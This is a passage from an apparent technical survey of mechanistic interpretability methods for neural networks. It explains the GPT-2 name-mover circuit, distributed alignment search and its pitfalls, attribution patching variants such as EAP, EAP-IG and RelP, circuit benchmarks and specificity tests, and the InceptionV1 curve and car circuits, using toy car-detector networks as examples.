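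| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do much the same, using the mark left by the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass this on to the last word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
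| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are missing |

The circuit passes along the fact that a name has occurred twice and where it first appeared, an intermediate result that isn't a word in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the position information but keeping the name changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Keeping the position but using a random name lowered it only to 2.45. The heads seem to communicate mainly through a pointer to the first "John" and less through the name itself. An input heatmap could give either "John" a high score, but it can't show the pointer.

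The circuit also led Wang and colleagues to predict that if the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

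### How complete is the circuit?

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. To test minimality, they checked whether each head mattered in at least one setting, and every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the two. The two gave similar results when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for bad cases found sets where the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out parts that the model can use.

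The faithfulness figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the experiments left all the MLP blocks running, and the model can't do the task without those after the first layer. A simpler circuit with only 13 of the 26 heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1. It omits the negative name movers, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that leaving out such heads can make an incomplete circuit appear to recover all the performance, which they call an unsolved problem.

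Backup heads can make ablation results misleading. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. From this ablation alone, one would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such cases overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour.

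Heimersheim and Nanda reply that compensation is usually incomplete. They cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023), in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, leaving 30% visible. This helps little here, where only 5% was visible. Path patching handles the problem better because it freezes the backup heads while measuring a name mover's direct effect, so they can't compensate. It measures what the name movers contribute in a normal run, while ablation measures how well the model performs without them. Both results are correct, so anyone who calls a head "important" should say which one they mean.

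### Testing a proposed algorithm

Unlike the search for the name circuit, which started from the network's components, causal abstraction starts from a proposed explanation. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and tests whether some part of the network plays the role of each variable. The basic test is an interchange intervention. The researcher sets a variable in the algorithm to the value it takes on another input, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether the two outputs still agree.

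One possible algorithm is "compute glass, then combine it with the wheel". The base picture has a clear wheel but no glass, (1, 0, 0), and the source picture has a windscreen but no wheel, (0, 0, 0.7). With glass from the source and the wheel from the base, the algorithm outputs min(1, 0.7) = 0.7. Copying m from the source run into the base run makes Network A give the same output.

Network B fails this test whichever part of its first layer someone copies. The windscreen picture has no wheel, so neither a − b nor a − c is positive, and all four first-layer units are 0, as they would be for a blank picture. The algorithm requires an output of 0.7 when the source is the windscreen picture and 0 when it is the blank one, but Network B has to give the same output for both.

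However, the result depends on the choice of pictures. If every picture in the test has a full wheel (a = 1) and glass values between 0 and 1, copying the units ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(a − c) makes Network B output exactly the source picture's glass value. Network B then passes the test perfectly, although it never computes glass as a separate quantity. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested.

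In a real network, the variable could occupy any subspace of a layer. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for one by training. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the researcher first chooses a layer and the number of dimensions for the variable. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the algorithm supplies the output that should follow the swap. DAS then replaces the part of the base activation that lies in the subspace:

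h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Here P is the projection onto the subspace, so everything outside it keeps its base value. Gradient descent adjusts the subspace to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs on which the outputs match.

DAS is a stricter test than probing. A probe only has to predict "glass" from the activations, while DAS has to find a subspace that changes the output in the way the algorithm requires. But both methods involve training, which may find something the network doesn't normally use.

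### Subspaces that are normally inactive

Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that patching a subspace can activate a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour. An invented layer with two numbers, h₁ and h₂, illustrates the problem. The first is 1 when a picture contains glass and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The output always equals h₂, which is 0 for every real picture. This layer therefore transmits no information about glass to the output.

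A patch along the diagonal direction gives both numbers equal weight. The difference between a source picture with glass and a base picture without it is (1, 0). Its projection onto the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), so the patch raises h₂ to 0.5 and the output rises with it. This happens even though h₂ never detects glass and h₁, which does, has no effect on the output. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the diagonal direction carries glass to the output.

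Patching the whole layer reveals the mistake in this example. It changes the activations from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which doesn't affect the output. When patching a subspace has a large effect but patching the whole layer has none, the subspace result is suspect. Real layers usually carry some relevant information, so the contrast will rarely be this clear.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) summarises a reply in which Wu and colleagues (2024) argue, among other things, that explanations found with DAS are useful because they still allow people to predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose of an explanation resolves the dispute. That seems right for someone who only wants to control a network's output, since the diagonal direction does that, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the network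 itself uses that direction to represent glass.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux and colleagues also asked how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit:

- 85 different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly when everything else was removed.
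- Each of these allowed 536 interpretations in terms of logic gates on average, or 45,543 in total.
- Starting from just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways of mapping the algorithm's variables to neurons that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms had at least one.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers had five neurons instead of two, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the benefit stopped growing at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts didn't single out one explanation either.

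Not all of these explanations contradict each other. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out, but a network with spare neurons may contain two copies of the same algorithm. The test for circuits is also weak, because a part of the network passes if it can do the task alone, even if the full network doesn't rely on it. For example, a side window with a wheel can produce a high car score alone, but that doesn't show that the windscreen was irrelevant. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used is stricter and might rule out many of the 85 circuits, but it wouldn't show which logic gates the remaining neurons compute.

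Méloux and colleagues concede that language models may not behave like toy networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at a larger scale has to show why. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and testing it in several ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends more varied and targeted interventions where several pathways could produce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues' caution about refusal also applies to circuits, because ablating one doesn't show that the behaviour is located only there.

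### Alignments that can fit almost anything

DAS normally looks for a linear subspace. A more flexible map between activations and variables could also capture variables that a network stores in a nonlinear form, but Sutter and colleagues prove that the test becomes almost meaningless if the map is unrestricted. Under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task then aligns perfectly with any network that solves it.

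Most of the result follows from two assumptions, that every input produces a different activation vector at each layer and that every output can be reached from some activation vector at each layer. A flexible enough map can then recover the two inputs from their vectors, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce a new vector that makes the network output that answer. The map itself does the computation, as a powerful nonlinear probe can. The theorem doesn't apply to Network B because it gives the wheel-less windscreen and the blank picture the same activations. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come close to meeting the first assumption, and prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet it if rounding is ignored.

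They then tried this in practice on the task with "Mary" and "John". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, using a reversible neural network as the map. The interchange intervention accuracy was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. On a simpler task, a small network with random weights reached more than 80%.

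Sutter and colleagues caution that the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and that such a map may be extremely overfitted and fail on new inputs. This is a fair limit on the theorem, but it is less reassuring about the experiments, where the maps did generalise to examples kept out of training.

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, and the same experiments partly support this. In the largest Pythia model, linear alignments became nearly perfect only after full training, and their accuracy followed a similar course to the model's skill at the task. A high score with a linear map therefore seems to reflect something the model learned. But the restriction assumes that the model stores its variables in linear subspaces. It could miss cases like the earlier example of two features stored in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, where recovering both features requires ReLU. Sutter and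 colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. At a minimum, researchers can run the same search on a network with random weights and report both scores.

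## Attribution applied to hidden units

Exact patching takes one run of the network for each part tested. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its attention heads, MLP blocks, input and output, so testing each one on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take more than 32 million runs. A researcher can instead adapt the formulas that score pixels and words to estimate the effect of each patch without running it. On its way back to the input, the backward pass computes the slope of the output with respect to every hidden activation, and the estimates use these slopes.

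### Estimating a patch from a slope

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the output:

estimate = (h_patch − h) · ∂F/∂h

Here h is the activation in the original run, h_patch is the same activation on the second prompt, and F is the output measure, such as the difference between two logits. The gradient of F with respect to h is computed in the original run. The method is gradient times input applied to a hidden activation, with the second prompt as the baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all components.

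The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly as the activation moves from h to h_patch. The car networks provide examples where the change is not linear. The original input is the usual picture (1, 0.8, 0.2), and the replacement values come from a blank picture.

| Replaced value | Exact change in output | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Network A: glass (m) | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Network A: wheel (a) | −0.8 | 0 |
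| Network B: wheel with side window (p) | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Network B: wheel with windscreen (q) | 0 | 0 |

Like the plain gradient, attribution patching misses the wheel in Network A because the slope is zero at a = 1. In Network B, it overstates the effect of p, because the slope at p = 0.8 doesn't reflect that q determines the output once p falls below 0.2. The scores are at least for different hidden values in the two networks, but someone still has to find out which activations stand for "glass".

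Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of a single connection. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the slope with respect to the receiver's input. Researchers can then keep the connections with the largest scores as a proposed circuit.

### When the slope is close to zero

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared attribution patching's estimates with the measured effects of replacing each layer's block with its average output in Pythia-70m, a small six-layer language model. The estimates correlated with the measured effects at only 0.05 and were 10 to 100 times too small. In five tiny transformers trained on bracket sequences, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to 0.59.

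McCann's explanation is that slopes become small and noisy once training has nearly minimised the loss. This is plausible for the tiny models, which get almost every answer right. It is less convincing for Pythia-70m, because training flattens the loss with respect to the weights, but not necessarily the activations. The size of the change may matter more there, since replacing a whole block is too large a step for a slope to describe. The work is a single-author preprint, and six blocks are very few data points for a correlation.

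Some output measures, such as KL divergence, always have a slope of zero when the model is unpatched. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's predictions are from its normal ones. Without a patch it is zero, its lowest possible value, so its slope with respect to every activation is also zero, and EAP scores every connection at zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed the remedy from integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the clean prompt x and the corrupted prompt x′ in m steps and averages the slopes:

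score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂(input of v)

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's outputs on the two prompts, v is the receiver, L is the loss and k runs from 1 to m. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough.

The saturated function from earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − h), shows the effect. Suppose h is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and varies linearly as the two are blended. Patching changes the output from 1 to 0, but the slope at h = 2 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no change. At the five blends, h is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying the average slope, 0.4, by the change in h, −2, gives −0.8, much closer to the true change of −1.

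EAP-IG still gives the wheel no credit, because the slope is zero all along the blend from a blank picture, as it was for integrated gradients. McCann avoids this by moving one component at a time and leaving the others at their clean values. By completeness, the result then equals the exact effect, apart from the error from using a finite number of steps. The 0.98 correlation that McCann reports for this method on Pythia-70m is therefore a check on the arithmetic. The method also saves no computation, because it uses 32 gradient computations per component, while exact patching needs one forward pass.

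### Replacing the slope with a relevance rule

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the change in activation but replaces the slope with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. In practice, this means treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass, such as attention weights, the scaling factor in layer normalisation, and the factor by which a smooth activation function multiplies its input. Where two signals are multiplied, RelP halves the credit so that it doesn't count the product twice.

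A simplified normalisation step, which divides a vector by its length, shows why this can help. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a patch sets the 3 to zero, the first output falls by 0.6. The ordinary slope is 0.128, because increasing the first number also increases the length that divides it, and the resulting estimate is −0.384. With the length held at 5, the slope is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.6, which is correct. But the second output rises from 0.8 to 1, and RelP estimates no change there because it holds the length constant.

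Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested the method on the task with "Mary" and "John", using 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap places. Across eight language models, RelP matched exact patching more closely than attribution patching did, with the largest gains in the residual stream and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

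That is strong evidence for one task, but RelP holds attention weights constant, so no relevance can pass through them. It therefore misses the main effect of the S-inhibition heads in the circuit described earlier, which is to change where the name movers attend.

The methods require very different amounts of compute. The table lists the approximate number of passes for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers.

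| Method | Passes to score all 32,491 connections |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | 32,491 forward |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs in 5 steps | about 5 forward and 5 backward |
| EAP-IG, blending each layer's activations in 5 steps | about 60 forward and 60 backward |

### Conductance and a heatmap for each hidden concept

Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced in 2018, divides the credit from integrated gradients among hidden units. For a hidden unit h and a baseline x′, it is

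Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

with both slopes taken along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Each term of the sum is the part of input i's credit that passes through h. If every path from input to output passes through a layer exactly once, the conductances of its units add up to the change in output.

EAP-IG lacks this guarantee. It averages the slopes and multiplies by the total change in the activation, while conductance multiplies each slope by the change at that step and adds the results. Suppose h = x² and the output is h². As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1, and conductance also gives 1. The slope of the output with respect to h is 2h, which averages 2/3 along the path, so EAP-IG with many steps gives about 2/3.

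In Network A, glass has a conductance of 0.8 and the wheel has 0. In Network B, "wheel with side window" has 0.8 and "wheel with windscreen" has 0. Conductance therefore distinguishes the two networks, which integrated gradients on the inputs can't do.

Concept relevance propagation, by Achtibat and colleagues (2023), draws a heatmap for each hidden channel. It runs layer-wise relevance propagation from the output down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel but one to zero, and continues to the input. On a photograph of a car, one map might mark the pixels relevant to a wheel channel and another those relevant to a window channel. Because the backward rule is linear in the relevance it passes down, the separate maps add up to the ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation map. Grad-CAM, by contrast, adds the channels together into a single map.

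To find out what a channel stands for, users look at the pictures in which it received the most relevance for an output. This step matters because the maps alone can mislead. Under the basic rule, "glass" in Network A and "wheel with side window" in Network B have the same map, (0, 0.8, 0). It marks only the side window, even though the value of "wheel with side window" can't be high without a wheel.

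### One set of techniques for inputs, data and components

Zhang and colleagues argue that these similarities are general. They compare attribution to inputs, to components inside the network and to training examples, and find much the same techniques in all three. Attribution to training examples means estimating how the output would change if an example had been missing from the training data.

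| Technique | Inputs | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace directly | Occlusion | Leave one out and retrain | Path patching |
| Shapley value | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Slope | Gradient times input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear function | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Integrated gradients and TracIn both add up contributions along a path. The path runs between two inputs in integrated gradients and follows the steps of training in TracIn.

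The comparison helps because the weaknesses carry over too. Scores for attention heads depend on the choice of corrupted prompt, just as scores for pixels depend on the choice of baseline. Unlike pixels, which an experimenter can set independently, hidden activations depend on earlier ones, so scores from different layers can count the same effect more than once. In Network A, patching the side-window unit has an effect of −0.6, and patching the glass unit it feeds has an effect of −0.8. These effects shouldn't be added, because the side-window unit acts through the glass unit.

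### How well do the estimates find circuits?

A proposed circuit can contain the expected parts and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small overlapped heavily with circuits found by exact patching, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than the EAP circuits on several of six tasks. They tested faithfulness by replacing every connection outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted prompt. Circuits found by exact patching were sometimes more faithful than both.

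Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared more methods on shared tasks and models. They built circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of a model's connections. Faithfulness f is the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers, and the main score is the area between f and 1:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where k is the circuit's share of the connections. Zero is best. The table includes a network trained to contain a known circuit, for which the score is AUROC and higher is better. The ARC questions come from school-level science tests.

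| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen 2.5 | Hard ARC questions, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
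| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average. The learned mask trains a weight for each connection to keep the model's behaviour with as few connections as possible. It was competitive but needed too much memory for the larger models. Methods that selected whole components did worse, partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections.

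Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also point out that it scores each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are missing. A better estimate of individual effects therefore doesn't always give a better circuit. Suppose a car picture has a side window at 0.8 and a windscreen at 0.79. Removing the side window lowers the output by only 0.01, and removing the windscreen changes nothing, so a circuit built from these scores could leave out both. Attribution patching gives the side window a score of 0.8, and a circuit that keeps it works.

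CMD is also barely affected by how well a method does on circuits small enough for a person to read, because circuits with less than 5% of the connections cover only a twentieth of the range of k. A method whose circuits all failed below that size but worked perfectly above it would still score about 0.05. Random circuits score near 0.75, which is what the calculation gives if every circuit with up to half the connections recovers nothing.

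### How well do the methods find variables?

In the benchmark's second track, researchers look for the part of an activation vector that carries a variable in a proposed algorithm, such as the country a city is in. The score is interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search trains a subspace for each variable. For neurons and SAE features, a trained mask selects among the existing units instead. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the layers, with the best layer in brackets.

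| Variable and model | Alignment search | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country of a city, Llama 3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Position of the right answer, easy ARC questions, Gemma 2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Position of the right answer, colour questions, Llama 3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
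| Carrying the one in addition, Llama 3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Alignment search generally performed best, as expected, because it is the only method that builds its features for the variable in question. It is more informative that SAE features generally did no better than a well-chosen set of "neurons", since the neurons in most of these tests are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special status. This is evidence against using SAEs to isolate a variable someone has already named, but not against using them for discovery.

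None of the methods found convincing evidence of a variable for carrying the one. Results for Gemma 2 were at chance. The models may not use such a variable, or they may store it in a form that these methods can't isolate.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports outside teams' results on the same benchmark. Three teams entered the circuit track. One averaged the scores from several methods and lowered CMD for the colour questions in Qwen 2.5 from the previous best of 0.05 to 0.04. Another removed connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data. It matched or slightly improved on the best earlier scores for several pairs of task and model, but scored 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama 3.1, where plain EAP had scored 0.09. The third scored whole paths through the network and reached 0.02 for names in GPT-2 small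 but 0.57 in Qwen 2.5. No method was best on every task and model, and the organisers didn't compare running times.

One team entered the variable track and added nonlinear functions to alignment search. On cities in Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries. Accuracy didn't rise for the variable that represents carrying the one. Arad and colleagues warn that an expressive method may learn to compute a variable instead of finding it in the model, as Sutter and colleagues showed. They ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the variables are in the models.

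### Does a circuit belong to its task?

Researchers usually support the claim that a circuit performs a task by showing that the model fails the task without it. This doesn't show that the circuit is specific to the task, since removing most of the network also makes a model fail at addition. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested specificity on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, the task with two names, questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard ARC questions. It used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

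For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of units by EAP-IG or RelP score. The task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these sets. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with single MLP neurons. They then measured three things:

- reuse, the average share of an example's own units that belong to the task's circuit
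- necessity, the extra accuracy lost by setting the circuit to zero instead of a random set of the same size and make-up, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy
- the specificity gap, the accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing another task's circuit

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
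| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. Removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but covered only a small part of what EAP-IG and RelP marked as important on any one example. Even 3.9% is more than chance, since almost no neurons would appear in half the examples if every example used a random 10% of them. Results were similar when activations were replaced with averages instead of zeros. The gap in damage between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's was then 1.6 points for EAP-IG components and 36.1 for EAP-IG neurons.

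The make-up of the circuits explains much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% holds about 24 components. Under EAP-IG, 20 to 24 of these were MLP blocks on average, whatever the task. Circuits that each contain most of the same 26 blocks can't differ much. The necessity figures for this model are also weaker evidence, because too few MLP blocks are left to form a random set of the same kind.

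Components that appeared in the circuit for only one of two tasks were mostly not specific to that task either. The exception was addition, where removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

The two scoring methods often disagreed about which components mattered. Their component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (components in both circuits divided by components in either), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. At this level, the choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up, because Li and Subramani calculated RelP's coefficients on the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to denoising. The car networks showed that restoring a value and breaking it can give quite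 different results even when both are measured exactly.

SAE features didn't resolve the trade-off. In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% for components on every task. Features were about as specific as neurons, though their circuits needed only about a tenth as many units.

A drop in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a circuit explains a task. At a minimum, researchers should also remove other tasks' circuits for comparison and check whether a second scoring method finds the same parts. Overlap between circuits is weak evidence of a shared algorithm. An earlier study found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for the two-names task also took part in a task about coloured objects. The model could be solving both in the same way, but Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between addition and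 science questions, so shared parts may do work that every task needs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and one of the three attention heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text.

Li and Subramani also consider that reuse may be a real and useful property of the models, in which case a non-specific circuit is not a failure of the method. That seems reasonable, but a circuit made of general-purpose parts still doesn't explain what is particular about addition. Their models were also fairly small, and none of the tasks required explicit multi-step reasoning or more than a short answer.

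The two-names task shows that a circuit averaged over examples can miss the important step. Li and Subramani removed the 256 SAE features that recurred across examples in Gemma 2 2B, and the model still got every answer right. When they removed the top 10% of features for each sentence, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence.

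## Circuits traced across layers: from wheels to cars, from Dallas to Austin

Researchers studying how networks build one concept from others have mostly looked at individual cases. In image networks they examine the connecting weights, which are the same for every picture, and in language models they trace the computation for one prompt at a time.

### Curves, circles and dog heads

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are the best-supported case. They respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each detector in the family prefers a different orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four of them concern what excites the neurons:

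- Images optimised to excite a detector show curves.
- The ImageNet photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected angle.
- It responds to artificial drawings of curves near that angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- If someone gradually rotates a photograph, the detector stops responding and the next one in the family starts.

The other three arguments concern how the network builds and uses the detectors. The incoming weights form a recognisable procedure for detecting curves. Neurons in the next layer that take input from the detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the trained one.

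The handmade circuit is the strongest of these arguments, because it would probably have failed if Olah and colleagues had missed something essential in their account of the weights. The account may still be incomplete, since the trained detectors also have many small weights that nobody has explained. The step from curves to circles has less support, because it depends on which curve detectors feed the circle detectors, and they don't describe a handmade version of it.

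The positions of the weights also matter in the dog-head circuit, which combines left-facing and right-facing heads in its last step. A "head with neck" neuron responds to a head only on the side where it belongs. When the two pathways merge, the areas in which they excite the merged neuron extend in different directions from the centre, so the snouts end up at the same point.

The evidence here is weaker than for curves. Olah and colleagues planned to test their theory by editing the weights, but the essay reports no such test. They also mention that some connections run more directly from parts of the head to the final detectors, bypassing the left and right pathways. The weights show that the network has an orderly route to "dog head", but not how much its dog recognition depends on that route. Removing the left-facing pathway and checking whether recognition worsens only for left-facing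 dogs would help to settle this.

### Wheels, windows and a car

The car detector is in a middle-to-late layer called mixed4c. Window detectors in the previous layers excite it near the top of the area it covers and inhibit it near the bottom. Wheel detectors do the opposite, and a car-body detector also excites it.

This arrangement distinguishes a car from a pile of car parts. If we ignore the car body and set every weight to +1 in the right position and −1 in the wrong one, an upright car gives 1 + 1 = 2. An upside-down car gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0, even though it has the same parts and would produce the same list of concepts.

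The signs of the weights don't show whether the detector needs both parts. A neuron that computes ReLU(windows + wheels − 1.5) gives 0.5 when both parts are present and 0 when only one is. With −0.5 instead of −1.5, it gives 1.5 for both and 0.5 for either one alone. The first neuron works like AND and the second like OR, although their weights are the same. Olah and colleagues report that InceptionV1 contains circuits for AND, OR and XOR, but they don't say which of these the car detector resembles. One could find out by testing the detector on pictures with only wheels or only windows.

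In the next layer, the network spreads "car" over several neurons that mostly detect other things, dogs in particular. Olah and colleagues take this as an example of superposition that serves a purpose, because the network already had a clean car neuron and mixed it with others anyway. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so the overlap should do little harm.

This explanation is plausible, but Olah and colleagues don't measure how accurately later layers recover "car" from the mixed neurons. Because "car" is spread across these neurons, someone who labels them "dog" based on the images that activate them most will lose track of the car one layer after the network assembled it.

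It is also unclear how common such circuits are. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they call their evidence for shared features anecdotal. That evidence covers only simple features, not the circuits for cars or dog heads.

### Automatic tracing in image networks

Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, which is impractical for most networks. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, automated part of the work. For a given picture, their method runs as follows:

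1. Choose as starting points the neurons whose activation on this picture is in the top 1% across all pictures.
2. Set one of them to zero and measure how far each neuron in the next layer falls. Ignore any that rise.
3. Keep the neurons that fall unusually far, provided they also respond to similar pictures. The measure of similarity is |S ∩ T| / |S|, where S and T are the sets of pictures that most excite the earlier and the later neuron.
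4. Repeat from the neurons just added until no further connection passes both tests.

A photograph labelled "scoreboard" produced 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock. Photographs of tanks, minibuses and moving vans shared a "wheel" circuit. ResNet50 mistook a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. Zeroing a circuit that responds to ball-like pictures raised the score for the correct breed.

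Across 100 photographs, removing the circuits lowered ResNet50's average logit from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 15.66, and removing neurons outside the circuits to 16.12. These comparisons are easier to beat than they look, because the circuits start from the neurons most active on the photograph, while many random neurons will be inactive on it, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing. Random neurons with similar activations would be a fairer comparison.

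The method is also better at following one concept than at showing how the network combines several. The similarity test favours later neurons that respond to the same pictures as earlier ones, so a circuit tends to trace a single concept as it becomes more specific. In one example, general blue tones became blue scales and then blue patterns on decorative objects. Because step 2 ignores neurons that rise, the circuits leave out inhibition. They would miss the negative weights of the InceptionV1 car detector and the competition between left-facing and right-facing dog heads.

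### Building an attribution graph

The most detailed traces for language models come from attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method replaces a model's MLP blocks with features that people can label, then computes how those features influenced one another on a single prompt.

The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder. Its features at layer k read the residual stream xₖ:

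aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

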